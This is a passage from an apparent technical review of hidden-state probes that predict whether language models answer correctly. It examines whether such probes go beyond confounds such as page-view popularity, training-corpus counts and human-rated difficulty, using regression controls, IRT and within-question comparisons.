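| Vicuna 13B | 0.60 | 0.26 |

These correlations set a minimum on how much variance KEEN explains beyond page views, because two predictors together explain at least as much as the better one alone. For Llama 2 7B, KEEN explains 0.64² = 0.41 of the variance in accuracy and page views explain 0.27² = 0.07, so KEEN explains at least 0.34 beyond page views.

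However, these are raw page views. Gottesman and Geva also tried the logarithm of page views with a threshold, and report that KEEN remained ahead for every model. But its lead nearly vanished in one case on a second task, predicting how accurate Vicuna 13B's biographies would be. There, the new scale raised popularity's correlation from 0.37 to 0.65, against 0.66 for KEEN. Adding KEEN to page views is therefore guaranteed to increase the share of variance explained by at least 0.66² − 0.65² ≈ 0.01. The increase may be much larger if the two explain different parts of the variance, but we can't tell from these correlations alone.

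In another test, they trained Llama 2 further on the Wikipedia articles of certain subjects, which changed the model but not the page views. KEEN's scores for those subjects rose, while scores for other subjects tended to fall, so KEEN responds to changes in the model. But further training on an article also increases the model's exposure to its subject, so the result is equally consistent with a probe that measures exposure and one that measures knowledge.

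Brzezinka tested this more directly by predicting errors from log page views and domain, then adding the familiarity score. The score improved the fit for Bielik-11B (p = 0.013) and Qwen3-14B (p < 0.001). This is the right kind of control, but the p-values don't measure the size of the improvement, which could be small. The Qwen result is also fragile because the model was mostly right about only 7 of the 240 real entities.

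The practical comparison also has a problem. Brzezinka considers a system that answers only when it is confident enough, and averages its error rate over every possible confidence threshold. For Bielik, the paper says the probe's familiarity score does better than popularity (page views), at 0.662 against 0.606. Lower is better, so the printed figures favor popularity. They may have been swapped by mistake, but until that is clear, the result can't count as evidence that the probe is more useful than page views.

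### Comparing only obscure questions

Another way to control for fame is to compare obscure questions with each other. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei built ConfabQA, a set of 784 questions, with 143 about well-known facts, 153 about obscure facts from before the model's training cutoff, and 488 about events after it. Qwen3-1.7B correctly answered 62% of the questions about well-known facts, 33% of those about obscure facts, and 20% of those about later events.

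The comparison is with the strongest of four classifiers that have no access to hidden states:

- One uses the words of the question.
- One uses simple numerical features, such as the question's length, the year it mentions and the number of capitalized words.
- One adds the question's domain to those features.
- One also adds the label "well-known", "obscure" or "post-cutoff", which is roughly a human judgment of difficulty.

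The probe correctly predicted whether Qwen's answer was right on 82.4% of all 784 questions, compared with 80.0% for the best baseline. On the obscure questions alone, the probe scored 80.5% and the best baseline 83.0%, but there were only 153 of these questions, too few for that difference to be reliable. When Kazei repeated the test on 30 random samples with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the probe's margin over the best baseline averaged +0.95 percentage points and ranged from −2.1 to +6.9.

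The obscure questions still vary in fame, so the results on them don't show that the correctness signal disappears once fame is fixed. They include who was the 27th president of the United States and which 1971 Walker Percy novel won the National Book Award, and these subjects must appear in a training corpus at very different rates. The probe could also have a good deal of information about correctness and still fail to beat the baseline. The baseline reached 83.0% from simple numerical features such as the question's length and the year, while always guessing "wrong" would score 66.7%. Because the questions come from templates, these features may reveal which template a question belongs to and therefore how hard it is likely to be.

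The results on PopQA look very different. The margin was +4.4 points for Qwen3-1.7B and +24.9 for Llama 3.2 3B. Part of Llama's margin comes from refusals, since Llama declined to answer 63% of the questions and Qwen declined fewer than 2%. Llama's margin was still large after Kazei removed refusals.

| PopQA, refusals removed | Probe accuracy | Best text baseline | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 79.2% | 75.9% | +3.3 points |
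| Llama 3.2 3B | 82.4% | 61.6% | +20.8 points |

Most of the difference in margin comes from how hard it is to predict Llama's errors from the text. In the table, the two probes are only 3.2 points apart, while the baselines are 14.3 points apart. Kazei rejects a weak baseline as the explanation and takes the contrast as a sign that Llama's hidden states contain much richer information about correctness, which the paper suggests came from training to refuse uncertain questions.

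The amount of data may contribute, since the Llama comparison used 102 right and 102 wrong answers and the Qwen comparison used 355 of each. A small sample hurts a classifier that learns from individual words more than it hurts a probe that, like this one, first compresses the hidden state to 16 numbers. But sample size can't be the full explanation, because the larger Qwen3-4B had a similarly small sample (129 answers of each kind) and its margin was only +5.8 points with refusals included.

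None of the four baselines uses page views, so they have to infer popularity from the question's words. Popularity figures were available, because Kazei used the popularity of the answers to choose a widely varied sample, with 160 questions from each fifth of the range.

Cheang and colleagues' shares give a rough idea of how much this omission could matter. With equal numbers of questions from their lowest and highest bins, 91% of right answers and 34% of wrong answers are about popular subjects. In a sample with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, a rule that predicts "right" for popular subjects and "wrong" for the rest would be correct 79% of the time, close to the Llama probe's 82.4%. Popularity would probably predict less well on Kazei's sample, because the model and questions are different and leaving out the middle bin again exaggerates the figure. Still, the +24.9 points can't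 be treated as information beyond popularity until someone adds page views to the baseline.

### The missing control

Page views are a substitute for corpus counts, which researchers can get directly for a few models. The training text of OLMo and GPT-J is public, and Merullo and colleagues have released their search tool. But a search found no study that regresses corpus counts out of a correctness probe. Studies of correctness probes either use page views or don't control for frequency, and the studies that count occurrences in the training text don't test these probes.

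A researcher could put several thousand factual questions to OLMo-7B, save its hidden states, and count how often each subject appears in the training text, both overall and alongside the right answer. The researcher would then predict correctness from the logarithms of both counts, with separate levels for different count ranges in case there is a threshold, and measure how much the prediction improves when the hidden states are added. Repeating the analysis with page views in place of the counts would show how much of the usual improvement comes from using a proxy.

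The mention count and the co-occurrence count are worth reporting separately. The mention count requires only the name in the question, so a working system could use it to decide when to look something up. The co-occurrence count also requires the right answer, which a system doesn't have in advance. It tracks much more closely whether the model had the chance to learn the fact, so controlling for it could remove the effect of the model's knowledge as well as the effect of the subject's fame.

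A third count, of how often the subject occurs with the wrong answer the model gave, might help with errors like the Obama and Chicago one. Hu and colleagues propose a mathematical model in which a language model gives a wrong answer when that answer's association with the prompt is sufficiently more common in training text than the right answer's. They couldn't test this directly because the training text of the models they used is not public. With OLMo, a researcher could compare $n(s, o)$ with the count for the model's own answer. If a correctness probe still ranked right answers above wrong ones when the two counts were similar, neither the subject's fame nor the relative frequency of the two answers would be enough to explain the ranking.

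## Difficulty as people rate it and difficulty for the model

A question's difficulty depends on who is answering it. A researcher controlling for difficulty might take difficulty scores from people's exam results, other language models' answers, or the tested model's own record on the question. Removing difficulty from a probe's score has a different effect in each case.

### Three meanings of difficulty

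- Human-rated difficulty is how hard a question is for people, according to their success rates or to expert ratings.
- Difficulty for models in general comes from the answers that many language models give to the same question.
- The target model's own failure rate is the share of wrong answers when that one model answers the question many times.

*Easy2Hard-Bench* (2024) is a collection of six datasets with difficulty scores. The scores for contest mathematics, programming contests and chess puzzles come from people's attempts, while those for GSM8K and two sets of reasoning questions come from the results of language models on a public leaderboard.

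Researchers usually have to measure a model's failure rate themselves. Lugoloobi and colleagues sampled 50 answers per question from small Qwen models and five from GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model.

Asking a language model how hard a question is doesn't reliably give any of the three. In *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs*, Brant, Kühn and Pang (2026) had ten models rate 1,031 questions from ENEM, Brazil's national high-school exam. Even the best models' ratings had only a moderate rank correlation with the official difficulties, which come from students' answers. The models also systematically rated the questions as too easy.

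### Item response theory

Success rates depend on who took the test. Item response theory (IRT) corrects for this by estimating the ability of every test taker and the difficulty of every question together. In the simplest version, person $i$ has ability $\theta_i$, question $j$ has difficulty $b_j$, and

$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - b_j)}}$$

A person whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of getting it right.

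Two classes can have very different success rates on a question and still give it the same difficulty. Suppose 27% of one class and 73% of another answer it correctly, and their results on the rest of the test put everyone in the first class at an ability of 0 and everyone in the second at 2. The formula sets the log odds of a right answer equal to ability minus difficulty, $\theta - b$. The log odds of 27% are about −1, so the first class implies $b = 0 - (-1) = 1$. The log odds of 73% are about +1, so the second class implies $b = 2 - 1 = 1$. In practice the abilities are unknown too, so software searches for the abilities and difficulties that make the observed answers most likely.

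ENEM uses a version with three parameters per question:

$$P(\text{right}) = c + \frac{1 - c}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

Here $c$ is the chance that someone with very low ability gets the question right, mostly by guessing, and $a$ is how sharply the question separates people just below its difficulty from people just above it. With $a = 1$, $b = 1$ and $c = 0.2$, a student of ability 0 has a 42% chance of answering correctly, compared with 27% if $c$ were 0. Those lucky guesses make the question look easier if its difficulty is measured by raw success rate.

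The test takers can also be language models. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, fitted IRT models to the answers that several open models gave to 1,040 planning problems, under up to three prompting conditions each. A single ability described the answers less well than two abilities that a problem requires together:

$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_1 - b_1)}} \times \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_2 - b_2)}}$$

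The first ability concerns the immediate effects of actions, and the second concerns what is reachable at all. A model with a 90% chance on the first and a 20% chance on the second solves the problem only 18% of the time, because the two chances multiply. Larger models were much better at the first but hardly better at the second. A single difficulty score can't capture everything that makes such problems hard, so regressing it out would leave some difficulty in a probe's score.

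### Why the model's own failure rate can't be a control

Suppose a probe reads the hidden state at the end of a question, before the model has produced any of its answer. Let $r$ be the model's success rate on the question, $y$ the correctness of one sampled answer, and $\tilde s$ the probe's score after a regression on $r$. Then

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\tilde s, y) = \mathrm{Cov}(\tilde s, r) = 0$$

The first equality holds because the question fixes both the score and the success rate. Whether a particular sample is correct is then a matter of chance, and the hidden state can't contain the result of a draw that hasn't happened yet. Regression on $r$ guarantees the second equality. The control therefore removes all correlation between any such probe and correctness, however much the hidden state reveals about what the model knows. Some correlation would remain if $r$ were roughly estimated from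 five samples, but only because the control was inaccurate.

If the model always gives the same answer to a question, $r$ is 0 or 1, so regressing out $r$ removes the correctness that the probe is meant to predict.

A probe that reads hidden states while the model is writing its answer can still pass this control because it may detect that one attempt has gone wrong on a question the model usually gets right.

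Measuring difficulty by how often other models fail causes a milder version of the problem, because the more those models resemble the target in training data and ability, the closer their failure rate is to the target's own. Human-rated difficulty is safer, since students' exam results don't depend on what any model has learned.

### How well hidden states predict each kind of difficulty

In *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, Lugoloobi and Russell trained linear probes to predict the difficulty scores from *Easy2Hard-Bench*. They tested 60 models with 500 problems from each mathematics set and kept each model's best layer and token position.

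| Problems | Source of the difficulty scores | Best rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| AMC, American school mathematics contests | People | 0.88 |
| Codeforces, programming contests | People | 0.81 |
| GSM8K, school-level word problems | Language models | 0.58 |

The gap between the two mathematics sets doesn't depend on which model Lugoloobi and Russell probed. The worst AMC probe reached 0.82, well above the best GSM8K probe. They take this as evidence that models represent human-perceived difficulty better than difficulty for other models, but note that scores based on models' attempts may be noisy.

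Another explanation is that GSM8K problems are all fairly easy, so their difficulty varies less. A correlation of 0.88 means that the variance of the probe's errors is about 23% of the variance of the scores. If the probe were equally precise on another set whose scores had a standard deviation only 58% as large, its errors would have 66% of the variance of those scores, and the correlation would fall to 0.58.

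The two kinds of probe also changed differently during training. Lugoloobi and Russell used reinforcement learning to improve Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B at mathematics, and retrained the probes at each step. The AMC probes held steady or improved, while many GSM8K probes got worse. After a regression on the training step, better AMC probes were associated with higher accuracy on a separate test, and better GSM8K probes with slightly lower accuracy. But these results come from a single training run, and the model barely changes between neighbouring steps, so the reported p-values probably overstate the evidence.

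The hidden states' representation of human-rated difficulty may also affect how the model answers. When Lugoloobi and Russell shifted the same model's hidden states in the AMC probe's "easy" direction, its answers became shorter and more accurate. If that holds for other models, regressing difficulty out of the hidden states could remove a cause of the model's errors as well as a feature of the question.

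### The same problems scored both ways

Lugoloobi and colleagues used AMC problems for both human-rated difficulty and the model's own success rate, so they didn't have to compare different datasets. They trained a linear probe for each measure on hidden states from before the answer, and compared each probe with a classifier that used only the words of the problem. The table shows rank correlations on test problems.

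| Model | Human difficulty: hidden states | Human difficulty: words | Own success rate: hidden states | Own success rate: words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low reasoning | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium reasoning | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high reasoning | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.25 |

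For every model, the hidden states predict how hard students found a problem much better than they predict how often the model solves it. The problem's wording alone predicts much of this human difficulty. A correctness probe trained on contest problems could therefore easily rely on human difficulty, which is a strong confound.

The probe for success does more than copy the human ratings. At the low reasoning setting, its predictions overlapped considerably with human difficulty, with a rank correlation of about 0.65. But at every setting it predicted GPT-OSS's failures better than the human ratings did, which a noisy copy of the ratings couldn't do. Lugoloobi and colleagues conclude that the model encodes its own kind of difficulty. The extra information could also include the topic or the form of the answer, which human ratings may not capture.

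How much would be left after regressing out human difficulty depends on how strongly the human ratings predict the model's success. If that correlation were 0.5 in size (an invented figure), the probe's correlation with success at the low setting would fall from 0.58 to roughly

$$\frac{0.58 - 0.65 \times 0.5}{\sqrt{1 - 0.65^2}} \approx 0.34$$

### What longer reasoning changes

As GPT-OSS reasons for longer, its accuracy on AMC problems rises from 60% to 78% and then 84% when the most common of five answers is scored. Its hidden states still predict human-rated difficulty about as well, but they predict the model's success less well, and the rank correlation between the success predictions and human-rated difficulty falls from about 0.65 to about 0.45.

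Part of the decline could come from the measurement. With only five samples, a problem that the model solves 90% of the time gets a perfect score 59% of the time. As accuracy rises, more problems tie at the top score and can't be ranked against each other. These ties can't easily explain a similar decline in AUROC, which doesn't depend directly on the share of right answers. For predicting whether the most common answer was right on AMC problems, AUROC fell from 0.793 to 0.735 and then 0.691.

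The evidence from other mathematics problems is weaker than it appears from the paper's averages. Lugoloobi and colleagues report that the linear probe's average AUROC on three other sets fell from 0.78 to 0.64, and that a small neural network brought it back to 0.76.

| Problems | Linear, low reasoning | Linear, high reasoning | Neural network, high reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, competition problems | 0.848 | 0.855 | 0.823 |
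| GSM8K | 0.767 | 0.680 | 0.610 |
| AIME 2025, harder competition problems | 0.731 | 0.375 | 0.858 |

GPT-OSS got 28 of the 30 AIME 2025 problems right at the high setting, so the drop to 0.375 and the recovery to 0.858 both depend on where a probe ranked two wrong answers. On MATH, longer reasoning did not hurt the linear probe's performance. The neural network did worse than the linear probe on both larger sets.

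The AMC result is still unexplained. One possibility is that more of what determines whether the model answers correctly happens after the probe reads the hidden state. Another is that the probe relied partly on difficulty for humans, which became less useful once the model could solve problems that students found hard.

### Hard for people, easy for the model

A probe can get worse without any change in the hidden states. In an invented set of 100 contest problems, half are easier for people and half are harder. With brief reasoning, the model solves 45 of the 50 easier problems and 15 of the 50 harder ones, and a probe that responds only to human difficulty has an AUROC of 0.81. With long reasoning, the model solves 48 of the easier problems and 45 of the harder ones, and the same probe's AUROC falls to 0.62.

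Suppose a human-difficulty probe gives every problem in the easier half a score of 0.90 and every problem in the harder half a score of 0.30, matching the model's average success in each half. It gives 0.30 to a hard contest problem that the model solves 99% of the time, even with brief reasoning. Regressing human difficulty out of the probe's scores leaves a residual of zero for every problem, including this one.

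A probe that perfectly tracks the model's success rate gives the same problem 0.99. The regression subtracts the 0.30 average for harder problems and leaves +0.69, so the probe still clearly predicts success. Regressing out the model's own success rate instead would leave 0.99 − 0.99 = 0, and the probe would look useless even though its prediction was exact.

Problems like this one make human-rated difficulty useful as a control. If the model failed on exactly the problems that people find hard, regression could not show whether a probe was responding to human-rated difficulty or to the model's failures. Mismatches between the two become more common as models improve. On AIME 2025, whose problems are hard for most people, GPT-OSS's accuracy rises from 40% at the low setting to 93% at the high setting.

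Lugoloobi and colleagues found that GPT-OSS wrote more on problems that people find hard, even when it could solve them reliably, and the pattern was stronger with more reasoning. Output length is therefore partly a measure of human difficulty, so a regression that includes both can't cleanly separate their effects.

### Regressing difficulty out of a correctness probe

*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) reports that few studies predicting whether a model's reasoning will succeed control for problem difficulty. Subhnil and colleagues did, with what is probably the most extensive regression control so far. They collected 144,000 attempts from each of two Qwen3 models, mostly four per problem.

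About 89% of the 35,854 problems came from *DeepMath-103K* (2025), a set of challenging mathematics problems rated for difficulty. Hidden states contain a good deal of information about these ratings. *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025) trained a linear probe on hidden states. The probe sorted new problems into clear difficulty levels and placed GSM8K's much simpler problems near the bottom.

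The correctness probe in Subhnil and colleagues' study is a small transformer rather than a linear probe. It has over 15 million parameters and reads hidden states from two layers at each step of an attempt. The AUROCs below use its score at the last step. The study's control is a regression on five variables, including the problem's rated difficulty and the length of the attempt.

The main results come from a split by problem, in which no problem has attempts in both the training and test data. For comparison, the researchers split the data by attempt, and 97.6% of the test attempts then shared a problem with a training attempt. With that split, a probe could do well by memorizing which problems the model tends to fail.

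| AUROC | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Split by problem | 0.814 | 0.809 |
| Split by problem, after the control | 0.729 | 0.722 |
| Split by attempt | 0.817 | 0.817 |
| Split by attempt, after the control | 0.732 | 0.727 |
| Text features alone, split by problem | 0.778 | 0.773 |
| Text features and probe score, split by problem | 0.815 | 0.813 |

Splitting by attempt raised the AUROC by less than 0.01 for both models, before and after the control. Memorizing particular problems therefore adds very little to the AUROC, although the probe could still detect difficulty in problems that were not in its training data.

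The text baseline is a set of decision trees that uses eleven features of the written reasoning, such as how often the model checks or backtracks, where the final answer appears, and the number of sentences. Its AUROC is within 0.04 of the probe's. Subhnil and colleagues had decided in advance to credit a probe with using information from the hidden states only if it beat the best such baseline by 0.05, so this probe does not meet their threshold. Adding the probe's score to the text features raises the AUROC by about 0.04, to roughly what the probe achieves alone. The probe therefore seems to capture nearly everything useful in the text features and a little more.

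The eleven features do not include the problem's difficulty. A baseline that combined them with the five control variables would be stronger, and measuring how much the probe adds to that baseline would answer the practical question more directly than either comparison does.

The choice of problems also partly controls for difficulty. Subhnil and colleagues used only DeepMath problems rated 7 or higher and the two hardest of MATH's five levels, so the regression removes only differences among hard problems. On a set that ran from simple sums to olympiad problems, difficulty could raise the raw AUROC far more, and the drop after the control would probably be larger. Even among these hard problems, any errors in the ratings would leave some of the effect of difficulty uncontrolled.

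To choose which layers to read, the researchers trained probes on hidden states from the middle of an attempt at each candidate layer, then measured AUROC separately among problems of similar difficulty. The chosen layers averaged 0.725 for the 4B model and 0.715 for the 8B model. These figures aren't directly comparable with the ones in the table because the probes read a different point in the reasoning, but they also show that rated difficulty doesn't explain all of the signal.

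### Does the probe follow the model's own difficulty?

Subhnil and colleagues also estimated the model's own chance of success by restarting it from many points in each failed attempt, usually 8 or 16 times per point, and recording how often it reached the right answer. If the rate never rose above 10%, even when the model started from the problem alone, they treated the problem as beyond the model's ability.

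The probe gave 72% of these failures a score of at least 0.5 for the 4B model and 80% for the 8B model, which means it predicted that the answer was right. For failed attempts that the model could still have rescued at every point tested, the figures were 49% and 47%. A probe that mainly followed difficulty for the model should give its lowest scores to the first group.

Another group of failures started out recoverable and became hopeless partway through. When these were divided into four bins by the best success rate measured at any point, the 4B model's probe missed 71%, 72%, 72% and 71% of them, from the lowest bin to the highest. For these failures, the final score hardly depended on how close the model had been to solving the problem.

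These results make it unlikely that the probe's final score mainly reflects how hard the problem is for the model. The score may depend more on how settled the reasoning looks at the end, which would explain why the probe often misses confident wrong answers. However, each restart could produce at most 4,096 tokens, while the original attempts were allowed about 16,000, so some problems that appear to be beyond the model may only need more tokens.

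### Difficulty computed from the problem

When nobody has rated the problems, a researcher can sometimes compute a substitute for ratings from the problems' structure. Kirin used the number of proof steps in a logic puzzle. Huang and colleagues used four features of planning problems written in PDDL, a formal language that lists the available actions and the goal. These were the number of actions, the number of predicates (the kinds of fact that can be true or false), the length of a plan and an estimate of the number of choices at each step.

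They regressed these features out of the hidden states of two Qwen3.5 models. Their probe predicts the two IRT difficulties of a problem rather than whether a particular answer is right, so the experiment tests whether hidden states contain information about difficulty for models in general beyond what the problem's description reveals. The benchmark has eight types of task, and each probe was tested on a type absent from its training data. The table gives the mean squared error.

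| Predictor | Qwen3.5 9B | Qwen3.5 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states | 3.29 | 2.72 |
| Hidden states after regressing out the features | 3.37 | 3.60 |
| The four features alone | 3.81 | 3.81 |
| The type of task alone | 4.00 | 4.00 |

Both residualized probes still beat the features alone. The control makes almost no difference for the 9B model, but for the 27B model it removes most of the probe's advantage over knowing only the type of task. With the control, the larger model's probe is the worse of the two, so Huang and colleagues' claim that the signal gets stronger with model size holds only without the control.

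Removing the four predictors raises the 27B probe's error by 0.88, which is surprising because on their own they improve on the type of task by only 0.19. They may be useful mainly when combined with other information in the hidden states. But with only eight types of task, one or two unusual ones could also produce this difference. The researchers chose the best layer by its error on the held-out tasks, which makes the uncontrolled probe look better than it would on new tasks. Each probed model also supplied about a tenth of the answers behind the difficulty scores, so its probe is partly predicting that model's own performance.

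## Controls that hold the question fixed

Page views, difficulty ratings and text encoders measure a question's features imperfectly. A researcher can avoid measuring these features by comparing cases that share the same question. One design compares a right and a wrong answer from the same model to the same question. Another tests whether a model's own hidden states predict its success on a question better than a different model's hidden states do.

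### Two answers to one question

Language models usually choose each token partly at random, so a model that answers the same question several times may be right on some attempts and wrong on others. The within-question AUROC takes pairs of one right and one wrong answer to the same question and measures the share in which the probe scores the right answer higher, with ties again counting as half. It is the limiting case of stratification, in which each question is its own group.

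A correct and an incorrect answer to the same question share its fame, length, subject and difficulty, along with any unmeasured features of the question. A probe that responds only to these features ties on every such pair and scores 0.5. *Inside-Out* (2025) used the same measure, the share of pairs ranked correctly, to define how well a model knows a fact, with 1,000 sampled answers per question.

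Only questions with mixed results count. A question that the model always gets right, or always gets wrong, supplies no pairs.

### Reading a logic problem before the answer

Kirin applied this test to Ouro-RLTT, the 2.6-billion-parameter model from the discussion of increments. Ouro is a looped model, which runs the same 48 layers four times for every token. In the Horizon Logic task, the model must decide from a short list of facts and if–then rules whether a statement is true, false or impossible to determine. The model answered each question four times.

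Earlier versions of the study used everything the model wrote before its final-answer line. An audit found that in 56% of the answers checked, the model had already stated the correct conclusion by that point, so the probe could have been checking a stated answer rather than predicting whether the model would answer correctly. The new test uses only the first 48 tokens of reasoning and excludes any attempt in which the model has already stated an answer. Kirin chose the cutoff without looking at which answers were right, and fixed the rule before generating the data.

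The first set has 599 questions. The second has 1,164 new ones, all with proofs of three or four steps. These are the AUROCs across questions, where difficulty can still help the probe:

| Questions and baseline | Baseline | Hidden states | Reported gain (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First set, token confidence | 0.515 | 0.758 | 0.243 (0.129 to 0.365) |
| Second set, token confidence | 0.530 | 0.683 | 0.153 (0.047 to 0.259) |
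| Second set, token confidence and six question features | 0.681 | 0.683 | 0.053 (−0.006 to 0.109) |

Token confidence means the average and lowest log-probability of the tokens the model wrote. The six features are the prompt's length, the number of proof steps, the numbers of variables, facts and rules, and which option is correct. The first two gains come from a combined probe in which the baseline features had little influence, so they are the hidden states' AUROC minus the baseline's. Part of the fall from 0.153 to 0.053 could therefore come from the change of method.

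Including the correct option as a feature is unusual, since nobody knows it in advance for a new question. Kirin included it because the hidden states contain information about it. On the first set, a probe trained to predict the model's choice picked the correct option for 70% of the questions the model got wrong. A correctness probe could use this information if, for example, the model is more accurate when the correct option is "True".

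The 0.053 gain also depends on how the software breaks ties when it divides the questions for cross-validation. Over 31 random tie orders, the gain stayed between 0.052 and 0.064, but the interval excluded zero in only 16.

The within-question result is steadier. On the second set, the probe scored the right answer higher in 74% of 73 held-out pairs from 43 questions, with an interval of 64% to 83%. The baseline did so in 52%, and only token confidence could separate the two answers because the question features are identical within a pair. A larger check scored every answer with a probe that was not trained on its question. The right answer scored higher in 71% of 237 pairs on the second set and 68% of 209 pairs on the first. So the hidden states contain information other than question difficulty that predicts correctness on this task.

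### What differs between two attempts

Two attempts at the same question start from identical hidden states because they share a prompt. The states diverge only after the model samples a different token. Whatever the probe uses to tell the attempts apart must therefore come from the 48 tokens, which can be read as text.

Kirin tested classifiers that take those tokens as input. A simple classifier based on words and letter sequences ranked 75% of the 73 pairs correctly, compared with 74% for the probe. Over all 237 pairs, it ranked 76% correctly and the probe 71%. DeBERTa, a small language model fine-tuned for the task, also matched the probe. The evidence is more mixed on the first set, where the probe beat DeBERTa in the larger check but not on the 57 held-out pairs.

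The probe's success also depends on when each attempt gives its answer. In 78% of the 237 pairs, the wrong attempt reached its final answer sooner than the right one. The probe ranked 76% of these pairs correctly but only 52% of the rest. Always picking the attempt that answered later would score 78%, better than the probe, but this rule can't be applied after only 48 tokens. Kirin suggests that the model may be moving too quickly toward a wrong answer. If so, the probe detects a sign that a particular attempt is going wrong, which is useful but quite different from detecting whether the model has stored a fact.

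Neither attempt to extend the result succeeded.

- On GSM8K, the probe ranked 53% of 253 pairs correctly, with an interval of 45% to 61%. The model got about 95% of its parseable answers right, so only 93 of the 2,000 problems had usable pairs.
- On Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, the checkpoint from which Ouro-RLTT was trained further, the probe ranked 57% of 102 pairs correctly, with an interval of 46% to 67%. Fewer than half of this model's answers ever stated a final answer. At the cut, most of the attempts that Kirin read were still adding invented options to the list in the prompt.

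Both intervals include chance, but they also include effects large enough to matter. Kirin calls both tests unresolved, which seems right.

### Factual questions and code

In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test on factual questions. They trained a linear probe on 10,000 TriviaQA questions and tested it on 1,000 questions from each of four datasets, with ten answers per question. The probe reads the hidden state after the model finishes reasoning, just before it answers. For comparison, they scored each answer by how often the model gave it across the ten attempts.

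| Dataset and model | Probe, all answers | Probe, within questions | Answer frequency, within questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, Qwen3-14B | 0.948 | 0.743 | 0.706 |
| TriviaQA, Ministral 3 8B | 0.919 | 0.723 | 0.773 |
| EntityQuestions, Qwen3-14B | 0.913 | 0.700 | 0.683 |
| EntityQuestions, Ministral 3 8B | 0.902 | 0.672 | 0.704 |
| NQ-Open, Qwen3-14B | 0.826 | 0.587 | 0.610 |
| NQ-Open, Ministral 3 8B | 0.816 | 0.587 | 0.630 |
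| SimpleQA, Qwen3-14B | 0.705 | 0.561 | 0.512 |
| SimpleQA, Ministral 3 8B | 0.628 | 0.555 | 0.533 |

Most of the probe's high overall score comes from differences between questions. Xi and colleagues say the probe mainly detects which questions the model can answer. That may be true, but a probe that mainly separated famous subjects from obscure ones could show the same drop in score when the question is held fixed. The test shows how well the probe performs without differences between questions, but it doesn't show what those differences are.

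The selection of questions also makes the comparison harder for the probe. Qwen gave both right and wrong answers to only 266 of the 1,000 TriviaQA questions. The comparison excludes the other 734, where its answers were either all right or all wrong, and its hidden states are probably most distinctive on those questions.

The within-question scores are still clearly above 0.5, which question difficulty can't explain but features of the answer could. A wrong answer may name a more obscure person than the right one, or one that appears less often with the subject in training text, and holding the question fixed doesn't control for this. How often the model gives an answer predicts correctness about as well as the probe does, so the probe may detect little more than whether this attempt reached the model's usual answer. When Xi and colleagues used the probe to pick the best of several answers,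 it nearly tied with taking the most common one.

Differences between questions dominate ordinary training data, so a probe may learn mostly those and neglect a direction that separates attempts at the same question. Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *A Heckler in the Hidden State*, a study of programming tasks, by subtracting each problem's average hidden state from the hidden state of every attempt at it before training the probe. This is the same as fitting a regression with a separate intercept for each problem, so the probe can learn only from differences among attempts at the same problem.

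The probe predicted correctness about as well as the models' own confidence did. For DiffuCoder-7B, which revises a partly masked program over several steps instead of writing it from left to right, the probe's within-problem AUROC was 0.842, against 0.838 for the best confidence measure. For Qwen2.5-Coder, an ordinary left-to-right model, the probe scored 0.677 against 0.703. The DiffuCoder figure is based on 95 attempts at 19 problems. Both probe scores come from the layer that scored highest on the test data, which favours the probe.

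Miglani and colleagues also compared programs that differed by one small edit, such as `<` changed to `<=`. DiffuCoder's probe still separated those that passed their tests from those that failed, with an AUROC of 0.670 on one benchmark and 0.692 on another. The probe must therefore be detecting more than a program's general style.

### Why a probe that reads only the question needs another design

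Many correctness probes read the hidden state at the end of the question, before the model has written anything. Cencerrado and colleagues' direction and Lugoloobi and colleagues' probes both do this. KEEN reads only the subject's name.

A within-question comparison can't test a probe whose score depends only on the question. Every pair of attempts at the same question has $s_i = s_j$, so the AUROC is exactly 0.5 whether the probe predicts the model's success rate perfectly or assigns each question a random number. A regression on the model's own success rate fails for the same reason. Testing such a probe with the question held fixed requires varying something else, most obviously the model.

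### Two models on one question

Ashuach and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a target model would answer a question correctly. One probe used the target's own hidden state at the end of the question. Others used the hidden state of a peer, a different language model of similar size, on the same question. All the probes were trained on the same labels, which marked whether the target was right.

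A peer model's states can also encode the question's fame, length and visible difficulty. If the target model's own states predict its success better, the extra information might be private to the target, such as a sign that it has stored the fact. The study calls the own-state probe's lead over the best alternative the "premium gap".

The targets were Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, and each also served as a peer for the other two. A fourth source was an embedding model of similar size, which does not answer questions. Three datasets test factual knowledge (Mintaka, TriviaQA and HotpotQA) and two test mathematics (MATH and GSM1K). Each target gave one answer per question, choosing the most probable token at each step.

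The table shows the own-state probe's AUROC minus that of the best alternative, averaged over layers. "Split" results include only questions that one model got right and the other got wrong.

| Dataset | Gemma, all | Gemma, split | Llama, all | Llama, split | Qwen, all | Qwen, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mintaka | +0.017 | +0.023 | +0.002 | +0.032 | −0.005 | +0.016 |
| TriviaQA | +0.018 | +0.034 | 0.000 | +0.018 | −0.010 | +0.015 |
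| HotpotQA | +0.021 | +0.025 | −0.012 | +0.020 | −0.007 | +0.015 |
| MATH | −0.006 | −0.010 | −0.005 | −0.011 | 0.000 | −0.004 |
| GSM1K | −0.025 | −0.035 | −0.014 | +0.012 | −0.011 | −0.060 |

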